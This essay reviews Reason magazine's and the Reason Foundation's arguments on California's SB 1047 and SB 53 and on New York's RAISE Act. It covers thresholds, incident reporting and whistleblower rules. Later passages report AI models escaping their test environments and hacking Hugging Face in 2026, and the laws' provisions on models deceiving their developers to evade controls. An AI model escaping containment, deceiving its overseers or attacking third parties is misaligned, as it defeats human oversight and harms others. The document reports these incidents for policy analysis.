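# Reason magazine on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and other state AI safety laws after SB 1047

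## Reason, the veto of SB 1047 and the lighter laws that followed

California and New York have enacted laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that take the most computing power to train. Both laws are lighter than Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to test their models, hire outside auditors and keep a way to switch a model off. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The American libertarian magazine Reason opposed SB 1047 and has kept arguing about its successors, as have the policy analysts of the foundation that publishes it.

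Reason magazine began in 1968. Its publisher, the Reason Foundation, is a nonpartisan nonprofit established in 1978 and funded by donations and sales of its publications. The Foundation's stated mission is to promote libertarian principles such as individual liberty, free markets and the rule of law. Its research staff publish commentary at reason.org, while the magazine's articles appear at reason.com. The magazine is editorially independent and its articles express their writers' views, so a Foundation analyst and a Reason columnist can disagree about the same law.

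Libertarians object to AI safety laws mostly over timing. They want the state to respond to harms after they occur, and they usually criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that whoever introduces a technology must first show that it is safe. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* responded to a Hawaii bill that adopted the principle by name. Its main argument came from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that when trying new things is harder, people try fewer of them, and old hazards that a new technology would have reduced continue to do damage. With AI, those hazards might be illnesses that faster drug discovery would treat. As an alternative, the writer turned to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who would presume new algorithms innocent and act on actual evidence of harm. The writer thought that product liability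 and other existing law already dealt with such harms.

Ronald Bailey (2023), Reason's science correspondent, made the related argument in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that nobody can design controls for failures nobody has yet seen. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In support, he listed confident predictions of doom that had failed, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 remark that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. His point about unknown failures is harder to dismiss than the list. The failed extinction forecasts, at least, are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

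Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*, expects precaution to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. But in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he accepted stronger grounds for precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sets a much lower threshold, under which a nontrivial risk of catastrophe is enough, even if nobody can put a number on it, and lawmakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help would clearly be irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is largely about how probable it has to be before a legislature may act. SB 1047 was also about harms that might be too large for society to learn from by trial and error.

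### SB 1047 and the veto

The legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation) at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It aimed to prevent mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and other equally grave harms.

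The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. A shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable one of the listed harms, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

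SB 1047 would have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve regulations updating the computing threshold. For a violation that hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

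SB 1047 was strict, but less strict than the precautionary principle as Reason's writers describe it. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable risk". They did not have to prove that a model could never hurt anyone, and they did not need a state licence to release one.

In August 2024, while the Assembly was still amending SB 1047, Reason published *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. The article argued that developers would stop releasing models that anyone may download and modify if they had to answer for other people's modifications. It quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said the bill would "shackle open-source development". Some of the details were out of date within weeks (a certification under penalty of perjury became a signed statement), but the article's concern still applied to the final bill, which extended the duty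 of care to modified copies.

The other attack, Reason's *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*, came out while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Its writer, an R Street employee, mocked the kill switch and doubted that state officials could ever understand the technology as well as the people who build it. The claim that the harms were "theoretical" came from a letter R Street and other groups had sent Newsom. The column also quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who called the danger an unproven assumption and said the federal government should handle it if it were real.

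Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not take up either of Rinehart's points. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and what decisions it made, and so put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Although Reason's columnist got the veto, Newsom rejected the column's reasoning fairly bluntly. He disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

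The bill's backers were also unhappy. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, whom Reason had quoted against SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and its leaders later described its approach as "trust but verify" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate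 Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as computation the developer still intends to use. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with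 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

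Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller company's report only needs to give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

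All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Under SB 1047, a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm would have counted. An incident can count before any harm is done only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The public will see the reports only in an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

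Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The last round of amendments removed protection for contractors, which leaves a gap because outside testers often find the problems.

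Penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the lower maximum and the removal of the audit requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still thought $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, supported the bill, arguing in part that without it competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

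SB 53 doesn't require a kill switch, create an oversight board or ban the release of risky models. The state doesn't approve releases or prescribe tests. Developers need only explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also creates no new liability for harm. If a model contributes to a disaster, its developer faces a penalty under SB 53 only if it also failed to publish or report what the law requires, misled the public or broke its own framework, although victims keep any claims they had under existing law. Because a company can be sued for breaking the promises it writes, it has some reason to promise little. The Reason Foundation's policy staff liked the law's restraint, as the title of their *California's AI law works by staying narrow* shows.

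### Three developers under SB 53

Three imaginary companies differ in revenue and training compute. Developer A has revenue of $600 million and a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, twice the threshold. Developer B has the same model and revenue of $50 million. Developer C has the same revenue as A, but its model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, half the threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | A: $600 million, 2 × 10^26 | B: $50 million, 2 × 10^26 | C: $600 million, 5 × 10^25 |
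|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports (15 days, or 24 hours) | Yes | Yes | No |
| No misleading statements on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| No retaliation against covered whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
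| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No | No |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Yes | No | No |

B must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not collect the $1 million if B failed to report one. B's employees could still go to court over retaliation. If a company with $500 million in revenue bought B, B would move into A's column the following year, because affiliates' revenue would then count.

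C has no obligations for now. But if it used slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning on the same model, the total would pass 10^26 and C would have all the obligations A has. Some of them would apply earlier, once C had begun a training run that it intended to take past 10^26.

SB 1047 did not consider revenue, so it would have treated A and B alike if the training cost more than $100 million. SB 53's revenue test therefore partly answers the complaint in Reason's September 2024 column that start-ups would bear the heaviest burden. But the trade groups pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and Newsom's own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. SB 53 also kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized in his veto. The legislature responded by having the Department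 of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and it conceded in the text that smaller companies' models might someday need a further law.

New York's legislature passed its counterpart to SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

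## The Reason Foundation's qualified approval of SB 53

In late 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, the Reason Foundation's policy staff published *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. They called the law "a better first step" than SB 1047, which they considered heavy-handed. But they thought SB 53's value would depend on how the state carried it out and whether California kept its definition of a frontier model up to date.

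The staff liked SB 53 because it requires developers to disclose what they do and report what goes wrong, without imposing rigid technical requirements or requiring state approval before release. They expected this to leave companies room to experiment and let the state base its rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Thierer, whom Reason had quoted on the precautionary principle, also wanted regulators to act on evidence of harm. The Foundation went further by accepting a new legal duty to produce that evidence. This is a real concession for libertarians, but a sensible one, because developers know far more about their models than the state does and have little reason to volunteer bad news.

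The staff also credited the law with following existing national and international standards, so that a company could use the same practices in several places. They suggested SB 53 as a model for other states, to avoid a patchwork of conflicting definitions. But they conceded in the same commentary that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior, which limits how much there is to follow. The law is more concrete on incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as California's, or stricter, and developers could comply with that rule instead.

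### The fixed computing threshold

The Foundation accepted 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue as clear, narrow limits for now, and noted that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who had recommended the computing figure. Its first reservation was that the figure will go out of date as training methods improve. By the Foundation's account, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, which means that a developer can reach the same ability with half the computation. If that rate holds, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP will, after *t* months, take

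10^26 × 2^(−*t*/16) FLOP.

Counting from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, this gives:

| Date | Months elapsed | FLOP needed to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0 | 10^26 |
| May 2027 | 16 | 5 × 10^25 |
| September 2028 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| January 2030 | 48 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

Developer C from the earlier example, which trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, could match a model at the threshold by May 2027. By September 2028 it could match Developer A's model, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would still have no duties under SB 53. The law would also still cover older models that used a lot of computation inefficiently, even after models trained with less had overtaken them.

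The assumed rate matters a great deal. If the computation needed halved every eight months, a developer could match the threshold model in January 2030 with about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the legal threshold.

The Foundation also assumes that the law should track a fixed level of ability. If the law were meant to track the few most advanced developers, the threshold might have to rise if their training runs kept growing. The Foundation's reading seems better, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt and the damage done, and neither depends on which developers are most advanced. The California Legislature also wrote in the bill's findings that models "behind the frontier" may someday pose significant catastrophic risk.

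The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are supposed to keep the definitions current, although only the legislature can adopt them. The Foundation's commentary mistakenly describes the department as newly created. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, existing law had already established it within the Government Operations Agency. The staff more reasonably questioned whether the department could persuade the legislature to act. At the rate of progress the staff give, the computation needed falls by about 40 percent in a year, so prompt annual updates would keep the gap fairly small, but it would no longer be small after a few years of inaction.

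SB 1047 was arguably the better bill on this point, because its Board of Frontier Models could have updated the threshold without a new law.

### Whether anyone learns from the reports

The Foundation's other reservation was that large developers must file their internal-use summaries with the Office of Emergency Services even when nothing has changed. Its staff feared this would create "bureaucratic sludge" that would bury important warnings. They described the summaries as quarterly, but three months is only the default interval, so the burden may be lighter than they implied.

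A bigger problem is that the law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, as Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out. A company could therefore file its summaries on time even if the underlying assessments were weak.

The Foundation thought the summaries would be useful only if the Office analyzed them and shared what it learned. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether it does, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The secrecy is reasonable because a frank report may describe an unfixed security hole, but it means the public has to judge the system mostly from the Office's anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

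The commentary's test for SB 53 is "the value of the information it produces". If the reports reveal patterns in how models behave and help the state respond, other states would have an example to follow. If they become routine filings, the Foundation expected legislators to conclude that transparency laws don't work and to turn to "heavier tools". Opponents of heavy regulation therefore have a reason to want the reports to be informative.

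### Too much or too little

Some free-market critics thought even SB 53 went too far. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote *More on SB 53* as the legislature neared its final vote. He agreed with the Foundation that the bill was less onerous than SB 1047, but thought that the risks were small and that the costs outweighed the benefits for companies of every size.

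Chilson's best argument is about the revenue threshold, which the Foundation had welcomed because it kept the law narrow. He wrote that a 10^26 FLOP model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". If legislators fear what a model can do, it makes little sense to excuse small companies from most of the duties. He saw the exemption as a political compromise and told companies relying on it to expect it to shrink. This is a fair criticism of the law's logic, but it supports a broader law at least as well as it supports no law.

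He also complained that the $500 million threshold counts revenue that has nothing to do with AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above that level in 2024. SB 53 gives each of them a reason to license a frontier model instead of building one. Chilson admitted that nearly all of them would do that anyway, because building one is expensive.

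He assumed that a large company that customizes somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53. A reader questioned this in a comment below the essay. The law's definition includes the computation for "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, and the reader asked why that would exclude a run by another company. If such runs count, a bank that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model could become a large frontier developer.

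Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected mainly to a state passing the law. In *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar (2025) wrote that the same provisions in a federal law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress", but that at the state level they do more harm than good by fragmenting the national market. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* also objected that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, though the law lets developers redact such material.

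Not all free-market think tanks have taken this side. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, the source of one of Reason's experts against SB 1047, reviewed the state laws a year after SB 53 passed. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he took a position close to the Foundation's, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

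Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, thought SB 53 did too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that although companies must keep the promises in their frameworks, the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expected the state to learn of broken promises only through the press, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The lack of verification is a more basic problem for the Foundation's test than box-ticking, because an unchecked report can also mislead the state.

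Without audits, the state depends more on whistleblowers, and critics disagreed sharply about how well SB 53 protects them. When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, reported that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. Three months later, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

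Chilson thought the whistleblower protections were too strong. An employee facing dismissal could get a court order with fairly little evidence, and the company could not have the order suspended while it appealed, so a weak claim might block a firing for months. He also expected the required quarterly briefings to company boards on whistleblower reports to create records that plaintiffs' lawyers could use. He thought companies would respond with cautious box-checking that did not improve safety.

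Chilson's complaint is mostly about how powerful the remedy is and Winshell's is mostly about who can use it, so the two are compatible. SB 53 gives strong protection to a small group of safety staff, but a software engineer who discovered the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues 2026), a long study of how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* defended the law for much the same reason as the Foundation. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, and a law that generates evidence should make it easier to decide when to regulate. Its authors are not entirely detached observers.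 One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group whose recommendations Wiener used for SB 53, and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

Even so, Singer and colleagues saw work left to do in their account of the law's first year. They wrote that California, as it begins to apply the law, must decide how detailed safety frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also wrote that the state needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to make sure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. They describe the law's approach as one that lets government bodies verify what companies claim, which sounds like the opposite of ARI's complaint. But SB 53 itself requires no audit, so the state has so far relied on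 companies' claims more than it has verified them. In 2026 Newsom signed two bills that begin to address this, one on independent organizations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors.

The need for better incident reporting had become obvious in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

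This is unsurprising because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A break-in at one company would normally fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic harm. The exception for models that deceive their own developers does not automatically cover a model that escapes from a test environment and attacks a third party.

The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A libertarian could fairly point out that voluntary disclosure worked here, but a company might prefer to keep quiet next time. The California Legislature had justified mandatory reports as a way to keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

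By the Foundation's own test, this was a serious failure. Its staff had feared a pile of reports with little in them. Instead, the law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face hack, an event people could have learned a lot from. The hack was also a demonstrated risk, the kind the Foundation wanted rules to be based on. Legislators could widen the definition of an incident without adding technical requirements or state approval of releases, so the Foundation could support that change without giving up anything it had praised.

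OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked for a change of this kind in August 2026. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI developer to do so. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it might not cover a model that escaped and did something else, such as copying itself to a rented server.

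State officials went much further in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends broader incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing from training through to release, and the power to order a dangerous model shut down. The Foundation had warned about these stricter measures and expected legislators to want them after reading too many empty reports, but Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The Office of Emergency Services had not yet published its first yearly summary.

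## Reason's objections to New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have banned some releases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. When a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the misuse was foreseeable and preventable.

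The bill applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It had no revenue test, so Developer B from the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue, would have had to meet every requirement if it had spent that much on training. Before a release, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court to order the developer to stop.

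### Who decides what is unreasonable

The Reason Foundation published *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's signature. Its main complaint was that the attorney general would decide what "unreasonable risk" meant, because the legislature had not defined the phrase or offered any "concrete examples, metrics, or probability thresholds". The Foundation concluded that legislators and the public would have little say as safety standards developed.

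The bill left the phrase undefined, but the attorney general could only bring a civil action, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill also gave no agency the power to make rules, although the Foundation wrote as if there might be "agency rule making". The attorney general would still have had some leverage, because a company facing a $10 million claim and a possible order against its new product might well settle on the state's terms. But that is the ordinary power of anyone who enforces a law, and much less than the "extraordinary discretion" the Foundation described.

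Reasonableness standards are also common in American law. Negligence cases depend on whether someone took reasonable care, and federal statutes on cars, consumer products and toxic chemicals refer to "unreasonable risk". In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, made a comparison with cars, asking whether parents would let a child ride in one without seatbelts or airbags.

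Legislatures rarely attach a probability to such phrases, because how much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and what it would cost to avoid. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so a developer that skipped a $200,000 safeguard that would have prevented it acted unreasonably. It could reasonably have skipped one that cost $5 million.

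Nobody knows P for a frontier model. Car makers have crash statistics, and federal regulators have turned the general phrase into detailed standards, but no such record exists for a chatbot's contribution to a biological attack. If P were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the developer could skip the $200,000 safeguard too. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much. A developer would have had to decide on a release without knowing what a court would later accept. Negligence suits also usually follow an injury, whereas New York could have sued over a model that had caused no injury.

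So the Foundation would have had a better case if it had objected to unpredictability instead of executive power. But that objection is also awkward for libertarians to press far. The Reason writer who opposed Hawaii's precautionary bill wanted to leave AI's harms to product liability and other existing law, much of which depends on the same vague word.

### Errors in the commentary

The Foundation got several of the bill's details wrong, apparently because it relied partly on an old draft.

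| Provision | Foundation's commentary | Bill introduced in March 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hurt, for critical harm | 100 million | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum fines | $5 million to $15 million | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Outside review | Yearly | Yearly audit | None |
| Spending that brings a developer in | $100 million on one system | Over $100 million in total | Over $100 million in total |

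The figure of 100 million people is presumably a slip, but a big one. Property damage aside, it would limit the bill to disasters that hurt more than a quarter of the US population.

The fines and the audit match the New York State Senate's March text. For a developer that had spent $100 million on computing, 5 and 15 percent would be $5 million and $15 million. Lawmakers amended the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, according to Plural's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The final version had fixed limits on fines and no outside audit, but it still required developers to carry out a yearly review themselves. The fixed limits were higher than the percentages for companies that had spent less than $200 million and lower for those that had spent more, so the change favored the largest developers. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting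 Frontier AI Risks* also listed the audits when the bill passed, so the Foundation wasn't alone in overlooking their removal.

The only $5 million figure in the June text concerned distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. But a start-up that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would not have been a large developer, because its total spending would have been far below the $100 million threshold. The distillation rule therefore does not confirm the worry that the bill could sweep in smaller developers, which the Foundation drew from Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had called key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

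The mistakes about the harm threshold and fines made the bill look milder than it was, while the one about the audit made it look stricter. None of them affects the point that the legislature left "unreasonable risk" undefined.

### Box-checking and broken promises

Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* (September 2025) quoted Will Rinehart, who had also criticized SB 1047 in the magazine, as saying that the RAISE Act put "checking boxes over achieving actual beneficial outcomes". He objected that it added reasonableness standards and five years of record-keeping to safety protocols and independent audits, although lawmakers had dropped the audits by then.

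His two complaints don't fit together very well, because lawmakers use a reasonableness standard when they do not want a checklist. The ban on releasing dangerous models, which made the June bill so contentious, was the part that dealt most directly with outcomes. Under it, a company could have filled in every document correctly and still broken the law by releasing such a model.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, answered critics in a statement that the Foundation quoted at length. He argued that many major AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to have a plan, make it reasonable or follow it. He said that writing the promises into law would remove any company's incentive to cut corners. John Bailey, Rinehart's colleague at AEI, later defended the state laws on similar grounds, saying they held developers to safety commitments.

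This answer works well for the safety plans, which should be little burden to a company that already keeps its word, but less well for the release ban. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers did promise not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But they were to set those thresholds themselves, while the bill would have let a court decide.

### What Hochul changed

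Hochul had already agreed on changes to the bill with lawmakers when she signed it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as signing "on the basis of this agreement". The changes were made through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that the legislature passes after the governor has signed the original. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original bill's 90-day delay had run out about a week earlier, so the release ban may briefly have been in force on paper.

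The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repealed the June text and replaced it with one very close to SB 53. It removed the release ban, along with the phrase "unreasonable risk", the distillation clause, the duty to keep repeatable test records and the attorney general's power to seek a court order. It added SB 53's revenue threshold, safety framework and definition of catastrophic risk. CIO Dive reported that Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" with California. The Foundation had recommended much the same thing when it proposed SB 53 as a model for other states.

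Some differences remain:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years |
| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | The legislature or a state office |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None of its own |
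| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has registered by filing a statement naming its main owners and paying its share of the state's costs. The law gives the state no grounds for turning away a company that has done both, so registration is not a form of approval. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

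The rewritten act removed the undefined standard but made the Foundation's worry about executive power more justified. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can now write rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that legislators never voted on. The office can't use this power to ban a release. New York agencies also normally have to publish proposed rules and take comments on them, the kind of public process the Foundation had found missing.

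Rinehart's criticism also fits the amended law better than the bill he was discussing. The remaining requirements are mostly to produce documents and keep the commitments made in them.

The amendments probably weakened the bill most on incident reporting. The June bill counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would arguably have met that test. The amended law uses SB 53's narrower definition, which California said the hack did not meet, so New York's shorter reporting deadline would do little in such a case.

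### The enforcement unit and chatbot speech

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and propose new policies, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). James (2026), in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, listed data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety as the unit's concerns. DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, will oversee incident reporting and has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

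A week later Elizabeth Nolan Brown, who covers sex, technology and law for Reason, wrote that some of the unit's aims were potentially dangerous. She mainly criticized a separate chatbot law that Hochul had signed on 28 October. By her account, a chatbot talking to a minor, or to an adult who has not proved their age, may not flatter the user, suggest that it has human emotions, use personal information it learned more than 12 hours earlier, or have any other feature that simulates companionship. She found these provisions broad and vague, and expected investigators to pose as teenagers and coax chatbots into breaking them. She also quoted Dan Frieth of the website Reclaim the Net, who called the law "a speech code for software".

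She had a similar worry about an existing law that requires chatbots to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. She argued that companies facing severe penalties would probably err on the side of caution.

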